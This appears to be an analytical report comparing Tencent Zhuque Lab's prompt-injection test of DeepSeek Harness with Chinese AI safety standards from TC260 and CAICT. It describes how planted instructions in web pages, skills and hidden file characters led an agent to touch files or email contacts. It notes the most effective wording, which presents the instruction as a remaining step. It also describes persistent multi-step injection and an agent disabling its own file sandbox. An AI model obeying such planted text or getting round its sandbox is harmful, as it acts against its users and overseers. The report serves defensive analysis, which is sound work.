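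In one successful attack, the lab asked the agent to summarise a web page of quarterly updates. The agent read the page and then used the simulated command tool to operate on files in a test folder, which had nothing to do with the summary. In another, it loaded a skill for summarising PDFs and tried to email a list of contacts. No company's files were deleted and no contacts reached an attacker. The article's illustrations show both happening, which the lab says could follow if a similar agent had greater powers.

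The 17.0% figure combines runs with writing goals and runs with action goals. It is the share of 560 text runs, about 95, that the judge model rated a full success with the most effective wording, which presents the planted instruction as a remaining step in otherwise finished work. Only 48 of the 560 runs had a writing goal, so at least 47 of the successes were actions, which is at least 9% of the runs with an action goal. This is still far above the 2.5% average for all wordings, so the wording does seem to be dangerous.

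According to Zhuque, the agent mistakes a claim on a web page for the true state of its task. This explanation is plausible because an agent working through a long job constantly has to decide what remains to be done, and it decides from text.

### How many paths?

The lab concludes that risk enters at more than one point, and its results for the carriers support this well. All eight carriers with reported results led to some full successes, including ordinary documents and web pages, each at a rate of around 5% or more in text form. The plain wording worked about as often as other wording, so an attacker wouldn't need special skill with words. A company that checked incoming web pages but not skills or chat messages would leave several routes open.

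Some routes were much riskier than others, though. Skills and hidden characters, which a computer can read but a person can't see, accounted for an eighth of the runs but almost a third of the full successes under the rule-based judge. The eight carriers whose results the article omits had an average success rate of about 3.4%.

Most of the disguised wordings also did badly. The article gives figures for five, and only three of those clearly beat the plain instruction. Subtracting the published results from the total shows that the other seven worked in fewer than 3% of runs on average, about half the rate for the plain instruction. A disguise can make an instruction harder for the model to follow as well as harder to recognise. These weak attacks pulled down the overall success rate, but a real attacker would soon stop using them, so that rate may understate the danger.

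The evidence on whether using files changes the risk is more mixed. Attacks in chat messages succeeded in 9.5% of text runs and 1.3% of file runs, a difference too large to be chance. The lab also says documents and spreadsheets were riskier as files, but each difference is only eight successes out of 455 runs, which could easily be chance.

The most striking result came from hidden characters, which succeeded 116 times as files but never as text. The zero is odd, given how often the writing goals worked elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that the model couldn't read the hidden instruction as text, but the software that extracted the file's contents made it legible. That software seems to have belonged to Zhuque's test plugin. If so, the 25.5% shows that file extraction can expose a model to text that a person would never notice, but it doesn't measure a flaw in DeepSeek's code.

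### What the average leaves out

Every run contained an attack, so there were no clean runs to show how often the agent would have called a sensitive tool anyway, or how often the judges would have found an attack where there was none. The plain wording can't replace clean runs because it is a baseline for comparing attacks.

The article also doesn't make clear how often the agent read the planted text. The rule-based judge put 21.6% of the runs in a separate category, in which the text reached the model but the attack had no recognisable effect. Adding the full and partial successes, the text reached the model in at least 29.2% of runs. The article doesn't divide the remaining runs into those in which the agent refused and those in which it never received the text. The success rate among runs in which the agent received the text could therefore be anywhere from the published 5.6%, if it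 refused in all the remaining runs, to about 19%, if it received the text in none of them. The data the lab posted may be enough to work out the actual rate.

Running each combination once is a good way to estimate an average over many attacks, but it can't show whether a particular attack works reliably. The ActBench results varied a good deal from run to run.

Each run was also a single short task. Tan, Dou and colleagues (*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, 2026) studied attacks spread over several steps, in which an agent first saves a planted instruction in its workspace and later acts on it. In a simulated OpenClaw workspace with GPT-5.4, these attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, while existing single-turn attacks on the same model rarely worked. A low score on a test like Zhuque's may therefore be weak evidence about the security of an agent that keeps files between sessions.

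### Other models and other harnesses

Zhuque tested one model in one harness, so the test doesn't show whether the model or the harness was responsible for the result, or whether another agent would do about as well.

Changing the harness can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* describes a study in which attacks on Kimi-K2.6 succeeded about 1% of the time in one harness and about 24% in another, with the same prompt and tools. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 was nearly the same in both. *Shattering the 99% Security Illusion* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with instructions hidden in an image. Claude Code refused them in all ten attempts, while two other coding tools running the same Claude Sonnet model followed them every time.

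The choice of attacks matters at least as much. ActBench's attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded in at least 73.7% of runs, whichever agent software the researchers used. V4-Flash is a different model, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 5% and 74%. ActBench's attacks were probably better. Zhuque's figure is certainly not an upper limit on how often attacks on DeepSeek Harness could succeed.

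Attackers can also combine techniques. In *DeepSeek Robustness Against Semantic-Character Dual-Space Mutated Prompt Injection*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that most studies either rephrase an attack or alter its characters, and so miss the effect of doing both. Zhuque partly meets this objection by combining each wording with each carrier, but it publishes no success rates for the combinations. The most effective wording inside a skill might work far more often than either average suggests.

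The result may already be out of date for DeepSeek's own models. According to The Straits Times, Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash-1017, released in October, did better than earlier V4 systems in several safety tests. Those tests covered behavior such as blackmail and obedience to shutdown instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

### Defences and DeepSeek's response

As in almost any agent, the harness runs the tools the model calls and includes the results in the next request to the model. Zhuque's advice follows from this design. The lab recommends labelling outside content with its source and level of trust before the model reads it, and cleaning up hidden characters and other file-format oddities. It also says an agent should track what is finished or approved in a trusted record, and should never rely on a web page for that information.

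For sensitive actions, Zhuque recommends a separate check on each tool call. DeepSeek Harness already lets developers add a guard that inspects a call before it runs and can refuse it. A later plugin cannot overrule the refusal just by running afterwards. The lab suggests basing the decision on the source of the request, the details of the call, the sensitivity of the data and the user's confirmation.

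The article doesn't show how well any of this works, because every run had the extra protections off. The lab could repeat the same 14,560 runs with a guard in place, then give the agent ordinary tasks to see how much useful work the guard prevents. The second test matters because a guard that refused every email would stop all the malicious ones but also make the agent useless for correspondence. Even a very good guard would not help with the writing goals, which involve no sensitive call to refuse. Tan and colleagues provide some outside support for tracing where text came from. They report that a defence of this kind protected their simulated workspace well, although it removed planted instructions from saved files and did not label incoming web pages.

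Zhuque also wants companies to review skills and plugins as carefully as they review code. The documentation described no official registry, signatures or list of approved plugins when noze read it in August. By 4 November, DeepSeek was reporting about 35,000 third-party plugins and planning an official marketplace, according to Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the test, but it acknowledges in its safe-use policy that "the Agent may execute commands embedded in content" even when they conflict with the user's task. The policy tells users to run the harness in an isolated environment with limited privileges, require human approval for significant changes, and install only reviewed plugins and skills. Much of this overlaps with Zhuque's advice, but the policy is undated, so it may have come first.

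On 27 August, a week after the article appeared, DeepSeek fixed a flaw that had let an agent switch off its own file sandbox, but The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) credits a different security firm with reporting the flaw.

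## How Tencent's risks compare with TC260's

Zhuque Lab chose its own attacks for DeepSeek Harness and published the results without setting a pass mark. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public also has to consider TC260's test, which has pass marks and covers rather different problems.

TC260's risk lists appear in four documents. The oldest is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), dated 29 February and usually cited as TC260-003. It led to a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April and which took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory, but it carries extra weight because one of its stated uses is the filing and registration of AI services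 with the authorities. The other two documents are TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) and Framework 2.0, which followed a year later.

### Thirty-one content risks

TC260-003 and the national standard share a list of 31 risks in five groups. The last column gives the minimum number of test questions a provider should prepare for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
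| Violating core socialist values (8) | Inciting subversion of state power; endangering national security, interests or image; separatism; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content banned by law | 50 |
| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 50 |
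| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; unfair or monopolistic use of algorithms, data or platforms; other violations | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights (7) | Endangering physical or mental health; unauthorised use of someone's likeness; damaging reputation; damaging honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other violations | 20 |
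| Falling short in services with high safety requirements (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is no help to the user | 20 |

Every item describes a problem with a piece of content. A reviewer can usually decide whether an answer insults a religion or reveals a trade secret without knowing how the user obtained it. An answer counts the same whether or not the user tricked the model into producing it.

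The drafters' own English title for the standard uses "security", but CSET mostly translates anquan in the text as "safety" because it considers the standard to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage. Most of what Xuanwu and Zhuque publish on AI systems is about deliberate abuse.

### The question bank and the pass marks

The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions and should update it at least once a month. Under the 2025 standard, the bank must cover every language and type of content the service offers. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the provider chooses the topics of the other 870 questions.

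Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. They do this once with people judging the answers and again with software, such as keyword filters and classifiers (models that sort text into categories).

Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot decline every question about politics.

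These refusal marks have a slightly weaker status than in 2024. TC260-003 required them, whereas the national standard puts them in an appendix of reference methods and keeps only the 90% mark in its main text.

The 90% pass mark applies to a bank of questions about risky subjects, which most users rarely ask, so it doesn't mean that one in ten answers users see may be illegal. The mark also applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a guardrail may catch some of the bad answers.

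TC260 also sets limits and pass rates for training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The provider must then check at least 4,000 items by hand, of which at least 96% must be clean, and at least a tenth of all the data with software, of which at least 98% must be clean.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

TC260-003 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of this. The national standard omits the passage, and the drafters don't explain why. They may have dropped it because nobody could check whether a provider had been cautious, or because the Framework had covered these subjects in the meantime.

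The standard's provisions on attacks, however, became a little more specific to AI. In 2024, TC260 wanted providers to monitor inputs for malicious attacks, and gave three examples. Two of them, flooding a service with traffic and planting scripts in web pages, are ordinary attacks on websites. Given those two, the third, "injection attacks", probably meant tricks such as SQL injection. The 2025 list puts injection beside data theft and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to mislead a model), so it is more likely that the drafters also had prompt injection in mind, though they don't define "injection".

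The 2025 standard also tells providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

However, the standard has no pass mark for any of these attacks. For injection, assessors check a provider's documents for a monitoring system, a way of detecting malicious inputs, and logs, so a provider with a poor detector and well-kept logs could pass. For backdoors, they review technical plans and training records.

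One provision in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China standard comes close to red-teaming. Among the measures a provider may take during training, it mentions a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs". A provider can only build such a bank by looking for questions on which its own model fails. But the bank is just one example of a suitable measure, and the standard doesn't specify how thorough the search must be.

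Under TC260-003, a provider should take measures such as suspending service to anyone who enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the national standard, providers choose the number themselves. This small change also matters for jailbreaks, because an attacker who needs a hundred attempts would quickly reach the TC260-003 limit, provided that the service recognised the attempts and the attacker had only one account.

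### Risks of the technology and risks of its use

The Framework covers far more than the standard and has no pass marks. In version 1.0, TC260 lists 26 risks, 13 from each of two origins.

Thirteen of TC260's risks are inherent in the technology and come from flaws in models and algorithms, in data, or in the systems that run them. They include bias, invented facts, stolen models, poisoned training data and adversarial attacks. The other 13 arise when people use AI. TC260 sorts these by kind of harm, under cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. They include automated cyberattacks, help with weapons, and "cognitive warfare", which covers fake news and social media bots used to shape opinion.

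A model that invents a drug's side effects has an inherent flaw. If a clinic relies on the answer and harms a patient, that is an application risk. The distinction helps in deciding who should act, since the developer can improve the training data and the clinic can restrict what its staff use the model for.

TC260's classification is less helpful for someone testing an agent, because prompt injection exploits an inherent weakness of the model, but the damage depends on how the owner has set up the agent. Zhuque's four layers separate flaws by how a tester would prove them, which suits testing better, but they don't show who is responsible.

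Some terms, such as "supply chain", also refer to largely different concerns in the two sets of documents. Xuanwu uses the supply chain of AI coding agents to mean a program's outside components. TC260's entry on supply-chain risk is about foreign governments using export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools. TC260 comes closer to Xuanwu's concern elsewhere in version 1.0, where it recommends that developers track and repair flaws in the products they rely on.

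### Version 2.0 and loss of control

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. In the preface, TC260 attributed the update to progress in AI that had been "beyond expectation", according to Jiang (2025) in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. The drafters pointed to reasoning models and to small open-source models that are easy to deploy.

In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 added a third category, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, including lost jobs, pressure on electricity and water, and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. Version 1.0's table of contents has only two categories, and *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also describes the third as new. It was published by SESEC, a project that keeps a European standards expert in China. However, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI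 Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that version 1.0 already had all three.

The drafters also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. A system's grade depends on how capable it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, that ten days after the release TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grades into a formal standard.

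Chinese commentators have paid most attention to the extreme risks. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy. Neither is likely to be an independent observer, because the named drafters of TC260-003 include a Hong Yanqing and those of the national standard include a Wang Yingchun.

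Version 2.0 differs less from version 1.0 than Sheehan and Singer suggest. Version 1.0 already included the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It also warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer quote version 2.0's advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, but that advice appears in version 1.0 in almost the same words.

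Version 2.0 goes into more detail. It explains that broad training data may contain basic knowledge about weapons, and that a model connected to a search tool can find more. On control, a new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with the principle that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. Version 2.0 also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

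Version 2.0 of TC260's framework puts a new emphasis on open-source models, which bears directly on Tencent's research. Version 1.0 had an entry on flaws passing from one model to the next, but without this emphasis. TC260 now warns that flaws in an open-source base model spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can train malicious versions. Xuanwu's universal triggers illustrate one practical risk, since an attacker computes them from a downloaded copy of a model. TC260 proposes only to strengthen the assessment of such flaws, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

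"Loss of control" has at least three meanings in the Framework. It can mean that an AI system tries to escape human authority. In the passage on weapons, it means that dangerous knowledge spreads beyond the people who are supposed to have it. Version 1.0 also uses it for systems such as self-driving cars that malfunction because of improper use or an outside attack. An agent that obeys a planted instruction fits the third meaning quite well, because its owner no longer controls what it does. It is not evidence of the first, because the agent is following someone else's instruction rather than a plan of its own.

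### The risks side by side

The table compares TC260's four documents with the Tencent documents that cover the most risks. "Tested" means the document contains or reports a test of the risk. "Named" means the document lists the risk, and "broad" means only a wider or related term covers it. A dash means the document has no entry or test under that heading, and a question mark means published accounts don't settle the matter. The column for Framework 2.0 relies on accounts by Sheehan and Singer, Jiang, SESEC and Geopolitechs, and the column for Tencent's 2024 report on Anderson and Ding.

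| Risk | TC260-003 | GB/T 45654 | Framework 1.0 | Framework 2.0 | Tencent's 2024 report | A.I.G. | Harness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political and other illegal content | Tested | Tested | Named | Named | ? | Tested | – |
| Discrimination | Tested | Tested | Named | Named | ? | Tested | – |
| Privacy | Tested | Tested | Named | Broad | Named | Tested | Broad |
| Jailbreaks | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad | Tested | – |
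| Direct prompt injection | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad | Named | Tested | – |
| Indirect prompt injection | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad | Named | Tested | Tested |
| Malicious tools and skills | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad | Broad | Tested | Tested |
| Data poisoning | – | Broad | Named | ? | Named | – | – |
| Weapons-related misuse | Named | Broad | Named | Named | ? | Tested | – |
| Deception by AI | Named | – | Broad | ? | ? | – | – |
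| Loss of control | Named | – | Named | Named | ? | – | – |

TC260 and Tencent both test the first three risks. A.I.G. covers political content and discrimination largely through its cnsafe prompts, and it tests privacy in both models and finished agents.

Tencent and TC260 differ most clearly in the next four rows. Tencent's labs test for jailbreaks, both kinds of injection, and malicious tools and skills. TC260's texts cover these, if at all, with general terms such as "injection attacks" or "adversarial attack". TC260-003, the national standard and Framework 1.0 don't distinguish between a user who attacks a chatbot and a web page that attacks the user. The two need different defences, since suspending a user who sends hostile messages may stop the first, but in the second the user has done nothing wrong.

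The standard's scope explains part of the gap. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio, video and other content for the public, so its tests cover content. An agent could read a web page, send a customer's file to an attacker, and then write a polite, accurate summary of the page that contains none of the 31 risks.

The pattern is reversed at the bottom of the table, where TC260 names loss of control in three documents and deception in one, while none of A.I.G.'s jailbreak datasets or families of agent attack is named after either. But TC260 doesn't test for these risks, and a provider couldn't use either set of documents to find out whether its model was likely to deceive people. A.I.G. has a small set of prompts about weapons. TC260 has no separate test for them, though a few questions about weapons might come up under terrorism or content banned by law.

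According to Sheehan and Singer, control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. TC260's approach fits their view, since it sets numerical pass marks for content but offers principles for the extreme risks.

Xuanwu's work mostly falls in the middle rows, since its trigger paper is about prompt injection. No row covers the insecure code that the A.S.E. benchmark measures. The closest of the 31 risks is probably grossly inaccurate content, but insecure code can be accurate in that it does what the programmer asked.

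The latest of TC260's four texts dates from September 2025, almost a year before the DeepSeek Harness test, so TC260 may have closed some of these gaps since. Geopolitechs lists the rise of AI agents among the reasons for version 2.0, which advises checking third-party tools for flaws before deployment. Geopolitechs also says the Framework is updated annually, and a 2026 version or standard might well deal with agents directly.

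### Sampling answers and searching for failures

Suppose assessors test a company's chatbot, Magpie, on 1,000 questions from the company's bank, and it answers 970 (97%) acceptably. It also refuses 294 (98%) of the 300 questions it should refuse and six (2%) of the 300 it should answer. At these rates, Magpie passes easily.

A red team then puts the same forbidden questions inside a role-play scene, and Magpie answers four out of five. Both results are correct, because the assessors estimated how often Magpie fails on the questions in the bank, while the red team looked for a way to make it fail and found one.

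Magpie might still pass if the role-play questions were added to the bank. If they made up 5% of the bank and Magpie failed 80% of them and 3% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 3%, or about 6.9%, so it would pass with 93%. It would probably fail only if role-play questions made up more than 9% of the bank.

The standard has no separate pass mark for each risk, so a model can also pass on its average score while failing completely on one subject. If a provider writes the minimum number of questions on one of the risks in the first group, such as ethnic hatred, they make up 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank and 20 of the 500 in the refusal bank. A model that always gave a bad answer on that risk but handled everything else perfectly would score about 97.5% on the first test and 96% on the second, and would usually pass both.

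Conversely, a chatbot that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would fail TC260's test, because it would refuse all 300 of the questions it should answer. This check for excessive refusal is a strength of the official method. Zhuque's test of DeepSeek Harness, which had no clean runs, lacked any such check.

Random sampling also has the advantage of producing a rate, which a red team that stops at its first success doesn't get. If assessors draw 1,000 questions at random, chance shifts the result by only a couple of percentage points either way.

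However, the rate applies only to one question bank. Each provider can build its own, so two companies that both score 95% may have faced questions of very different difficulty. TC260-003 also allows the provider to carry out the assessment itself. If it does, the legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal side must sign the report, although one person may sign in two roles. The signatures give managers a reason to take the test seriously.

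The 2025 standard also encourages providers to improve a model with a bank of risky questions and then test it again. It doesn't require these questions to differ from the ones in the official test, so a model could do well partly because the provider had already used the test questions to improve it. A.I.G.'s public prompts have the same problem.

A cautious provider would use both methods, the official test to find out how the chatbot treats ordinary users and a red team to find out what a hostile user could achieve. It could then add the red team's successful attacks to its question bank at each monthly update.

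### Who drafted the documents

Tencent is not among the 35 organisations that TC260-003 lists as its drafters, or the 41 listed in the national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Several of its competitors, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud, are on both lists, and DeepSeek is only on the second. Tencent may still have commented on the drafts, which were public from October 2023.

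Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities, Tencent's partners on the 2024 report, are also on both lists. Each has many research groups, so the overlap doesn't show that the same people worked on both projects or that ideas passed from one to the other.

It is unclear what part, if any, Tencent played in Framework 2.0. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the official announcement, China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting with AI institutions, research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer name Alibaba and Huawei as examples of the companies in the acknowledgements, but do not give a full list.

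TC260-003 and the national standard don't cite Tencent, but they don't cite any other company's research either. They refer only to other Chinese standards, official guidelines and regulations.

Tencent's 2024 report came out a month before the final TC260-003. Tencent could have read the October 2023 draft, but the overlap between the two documents is not evidence that it did. Privacy was also on the OWASP list that the report used, and almost any list of AI risks would include it.

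The clearest connection is the cnsafe dataset in Tencent's tool A.I.G. The dataset's categories very probably come from TC260-003, but indirectly, through other people's research.

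## How Tencent's risks compare with CAICT's

Unlike TC260, CAICT sets no pass marks in its risk reports, but it covers attacks on models in more detail. In December 2023, SenseTime and CAICT warned of prompt injection through files and web links, almost a year before Xuanwu's researchers published their paper on triggers.

CAICT's current position appears in a general report from January 2026 and a guide to AI agents from the same year. In the report, CAICT argues that AI is harder to secure than ordinary networks and data because the risks take more forms, defences are still experimental and testing is more difficult. The report extends a risk management framework that CAICT published in December 2024. The China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA, 2026), whose secretariat CAICT runs, published the guide. It covers OpenClaw and similar agents, and lists risks in permissions, tool calls, session separation,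 configuration and maintenance.

### Four steps for managing risk

The December 2024 framework is for organisations that supply AI technology or products built on it. CAICT divides the work into four steps:

1. In system governance, the organisation appoints a team, trains its staff, sets rules for each stage of a system's life and vets outside suppliers.
2. In risk identification, it looks for flaws in the system and for harm that the system could do in use.
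3. In risk assessment, it estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, and compares this with what it is prepared to accept.
4. In risk response, it avoids, reduces, shares or accepts each risk, then checks how much risk remains.

Red-teaming belongs to the second step. CAICT wants a red team to attack the software, data and model while a blue team defends them. It also recommends constant monitoring, because testing misses many attacks.

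CAICT's recommended response depends on how the risk is assessed. For example, if a hospital's note-taking system sometimes invents drug doses, the harm is far more severe than the hospital could accept, so the risk has high priority. If the developer can't fix it soon, CAICT advises postponing or cancelling the system. For a risk that could cost a lot of money but would hardly affect society, CAICT suggests buying insurance.

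Tencent's attack success rates are only part of what this assessment needs. A company would also have to estimate how many attacks to expect and how much damage each success would do. Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) found a 2.5% success rate for harmful actions in DeepSeek Harness. At that rate, a company whose agent read 1,000 such attacks a year would suffer about 25 successes, but with two attacks a year it would suffer about one every 20 years.

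### CAICT's list of risks

Like TC260, CAICT separates the inherent risks of the technology from the risks of its use, which it calls derived risks. The first three rows of the table list inherent risks, and the last three list derived risks.

| Where the risk lies | Risks |
|---|---|
| Data | Harmful or poisoned training data and careless labelling, which can lead to errors, illegal content and bias; sensitive information left in the data |
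| Algorithms and models | Decisions that nobody can explain; prompt injection and other attacks; theft of or tampering with the model |
| Computing power, networks, software and hardware | Backdoors and other security flaws |
| Individuals and organisations | Leaks of private data and trade secrets through careless use; infringement of intellectual property; fraud and other crime; false information; ethical harm |
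| The country and society | Manipulation of public opinion and interference in politics; lost and changed jobs |
| Humanity | Energy use and carbon emissions; misuse for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |

"Derived" is broader here than "derivative" in TC260's Framework 2.0, because it includes crime and other misuse as well as wider effects on society. CAICT also mentions loss of control as an inherent problem that can cause trouble in operation, but doesn't discuss it further in this list.

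CAICT tests models for some of these risks with its AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched through AIIA in April 2024. By December, the benchmark had more than 500,000 test inputs on forbidden content, information leaks and social ethics. It also had over 80 templates for prompt attacks and dozens of attacks that combine text and images. Tencent's A.I.G. has far fewer harmful prompts, but anyone can read them and run the tests. CAICT's report gives no scores for named models.

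### The report by Alibaba Cloud and CAICT

In their 2024 report on large-model security, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT treat protecting models and using them in security work as separate activities, while Tencent's labs call both "AI security".

The part on using models grades each use by maturity. Answering security questions and writing incident reports get L4, the highest grade awarded. Finding unknown software flaws gets L1 because of false alarms and poor explanations. The L1 grade is now out of date, judging by the flaw that Xuanwu's Atuin found in gnark in August 2025 and Atuin's later benchmark result.

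The part on protecting models starts with four general goals: trustworthy training data, reliable models, stable platforms and controllable applications. It then lists 13 properties, including fairness, confidentiality and robustness, and four things to protect: systems, data, users and behaviour. "Behaviour" covers what users do with the system and the calls it makes to other systems, so it would include an agent's use of tools. The part ends with 16 specific protective measures. For example, a reliable model needs to be robust, and a developer can make it more robust by training it on examples of attacks.

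The report also lists 16 major risks, which it defines as likely and serious. The last column of the table adds the closest work by Tencent.

| Group | Major risks | Closest work by Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unlawful collection; illegal or harmful content; poisoning; poor quality; too little variety | Poisoning is on the OWASP list in the 2024 report |
| Algorithm and model | Poor robustness; hallucination; bias; decisions that are hard to explain | A.I.G.'s jailbreak tests and discrimination prompts; explainable AI in the 2024 report |
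| System platform | Flaws in machine-learning frameworks, development tools, system logic and plug-ins | A.I.G.'s scans of infrastructure, MCP servers and skills |
| Business application | Illegal or harmful output; data leaks; malicious users | A.I.G.'s jailbreak and data-leakage tests |

The overlap is greatest for the system platform, where A.I.G. looks for many of the same flaws. The risks also overlap on data leaks. The report warns that attackers can extract training data from a model, and Tencent Zhuque Lab's *[Open Source] A.I.G Releases Agent Security Drill SKILL* (2026) says the lab found in 2024 that repeated sequences of special characters could make models reveal training data, including personal information.

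### An instruction hidden in a brochure

Suppose a travel company's agent can read and delete email. An employee asks it to summarise a hotel brochure. The brochure contains a hidden instruction to delete every message from a rival hotel. The agent deletes the messages and then writes a good summary.

The table applies each scheme's definitions to this case.

| Scheme | Where the case belongs | Who has to act |
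|---|---|---|
| SenseTime and CAICT, 2023 | Model | Mainly the model's developer |
| Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, 2024 | Robustness and plug-ins | The developers of the model and the email plug-in, and the user |
| CAICT, December 2024 | Cause under algorithms and models; damage under individuals and organisations | The technology provider and the application provider |
| AIIA, 2026 | Permissions and tool calls | The agent's provider and the company using it |
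| Zhuque Lab's four layers, 2026 | Agent behaviour | Not specified |

Under the 2023 scheme, the travel company would go to the model's developer, who could test the model with hostile prompts and train it further. SenseTime and CAICT also recommend filtering a model's inputs and outputs. However, they were mainly worried about attackers making the model generate harmful content, and a filter that checked only the summary would find nothing wrong.

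Under the December 2024 framework, the technology provider has to build a safe model and supply tools for controlling it, and the application provider has to monitor the finished product. This division is sensible, but it gives the travel company no clear responsibility if it bought the agent ready-made. AIIA's guide covers companies that use agents as well as those that provide them. Its principles include controllable permissions and traceable risks. For the travel company, these could mean preventing the agent from deleting email and recording its actions so that someone could find out why the messages disappeared.

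Alibaba Cloud and CAICT give the most practical advice for this case in their report. On the model side, they suggest training on examples of injection, using special symbols to separate instructions from other text, and putting the real task after the untrusted text. Putting the task last suits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent usually opens the document after it has received the task. Its software would have to repeat the task every time the agent read something.

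The developer should leave out any plug-in function that the job doesn't require. If the email plug-in can only read messages, the brochure can't make the agent delete any. If the company needs deletion, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend asking the user to approve it, to reduce the risk from indirect prompt injection. This should work well if such requests are rare, but an employee who approves 50 a day will probably stop reading them.

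Zhuque's layers help a tester find the problem but don't show who should fix it. After the DeepSeek Harness test, the lab advised labeling outside content and checking each tool call, which is mostly work for whoever builds the agent.

### Risks on only one side

The clearest gaps in Tencent's coverage are jobs, energy use and carbon emissions. Its labs' documents don't cover them, and neither Anderson nor Ding mentions them in describing the 2024 report, though the report may still cover them. The same is true of unlawful data collection and a lack of variety in training data.

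Tencent covers hallucination only indirectly. Overreliance is on the OWASP list, and A.I.G. has a small set of prompts about misinformation. But a jailbreak test checks whether a model will produce something forbidden, not whether it answers permitted questions correctly.

CAICT's 2023 and 2024 reports do not list insecure code written by models, which A.S.E. measures. They discuss flaws in the software that runs a model and criminals who use models to write malware, but not the case of an honest programmer who asks for a search box and gets one with a security hole. They also have no close counterpart to Xuanwu's finding that coding agents choose unsafe components, because CAICT's advice on the software supply chain concerns the components of the AI system itself.

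Malicious agent skills partly match the risks CAICT described. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT wrote mainly about plug-ins with accidental flaws, although they advised developers to choose trustworthy suppliers. A skill written to do harm is a different problem because its author has no interest in fixing it. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026), attackers uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub in late January 2026, well after the 2024 reports came out, and users installed them 247,000 times.

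The two sides also use some terms differently. SenseTime and CAICT classed jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection, along with hijacking a model's task and stealing its hidden instructions. A high rate of "prompt injection" under their definition could therefore mean that users were tricking a chatbot without any planted text.

### What Tencent and CAICT did together

Tencent was not a main contributor to the 2023 report by SenseTime and CAICT. It had a small part in CAICT's 2024 report with Alibaba Cloud, as one of 31 participating organisations. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's security research institute wrote the core chapters and edited the whole report. The work included drafting, interviews and a round of comments, but the report doesn't say what each participant did. The December 2024 risk report doesn't list its contributors.

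Tencent made a more definite commitment that same month, when it became one of the first 17 companies to sign AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories promised to:

- appoint someone to lead on AI safety and manage risk throughout a system's life;
- red-team models before releasing or updating them;
- protect training data and users' data;
- test their infrastructure for security flaws;
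- tell the public what their models can and can't do;
- study the risks of new applications such as agents, and share the results.

Zhuque's publications on agents are good evidence that Tencent is keeping the last commitment. They are weak evidence that it is keeping the second, because a test of DeepSeek's product doesn't show how thoroughly Tencent tests Hunyuan. The commitments are self-regulation, with no deadlines, penalties or compulsory outside tests.

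*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the two groups as moving closer together, but their commitments still differ. According to CAICT, the 16 companies that signed separate commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to set risk thresholds and to pause development if the risks became too great. AIIA's signatories agreed to set "realistic safety risk baselines" but did not promise to pause development.

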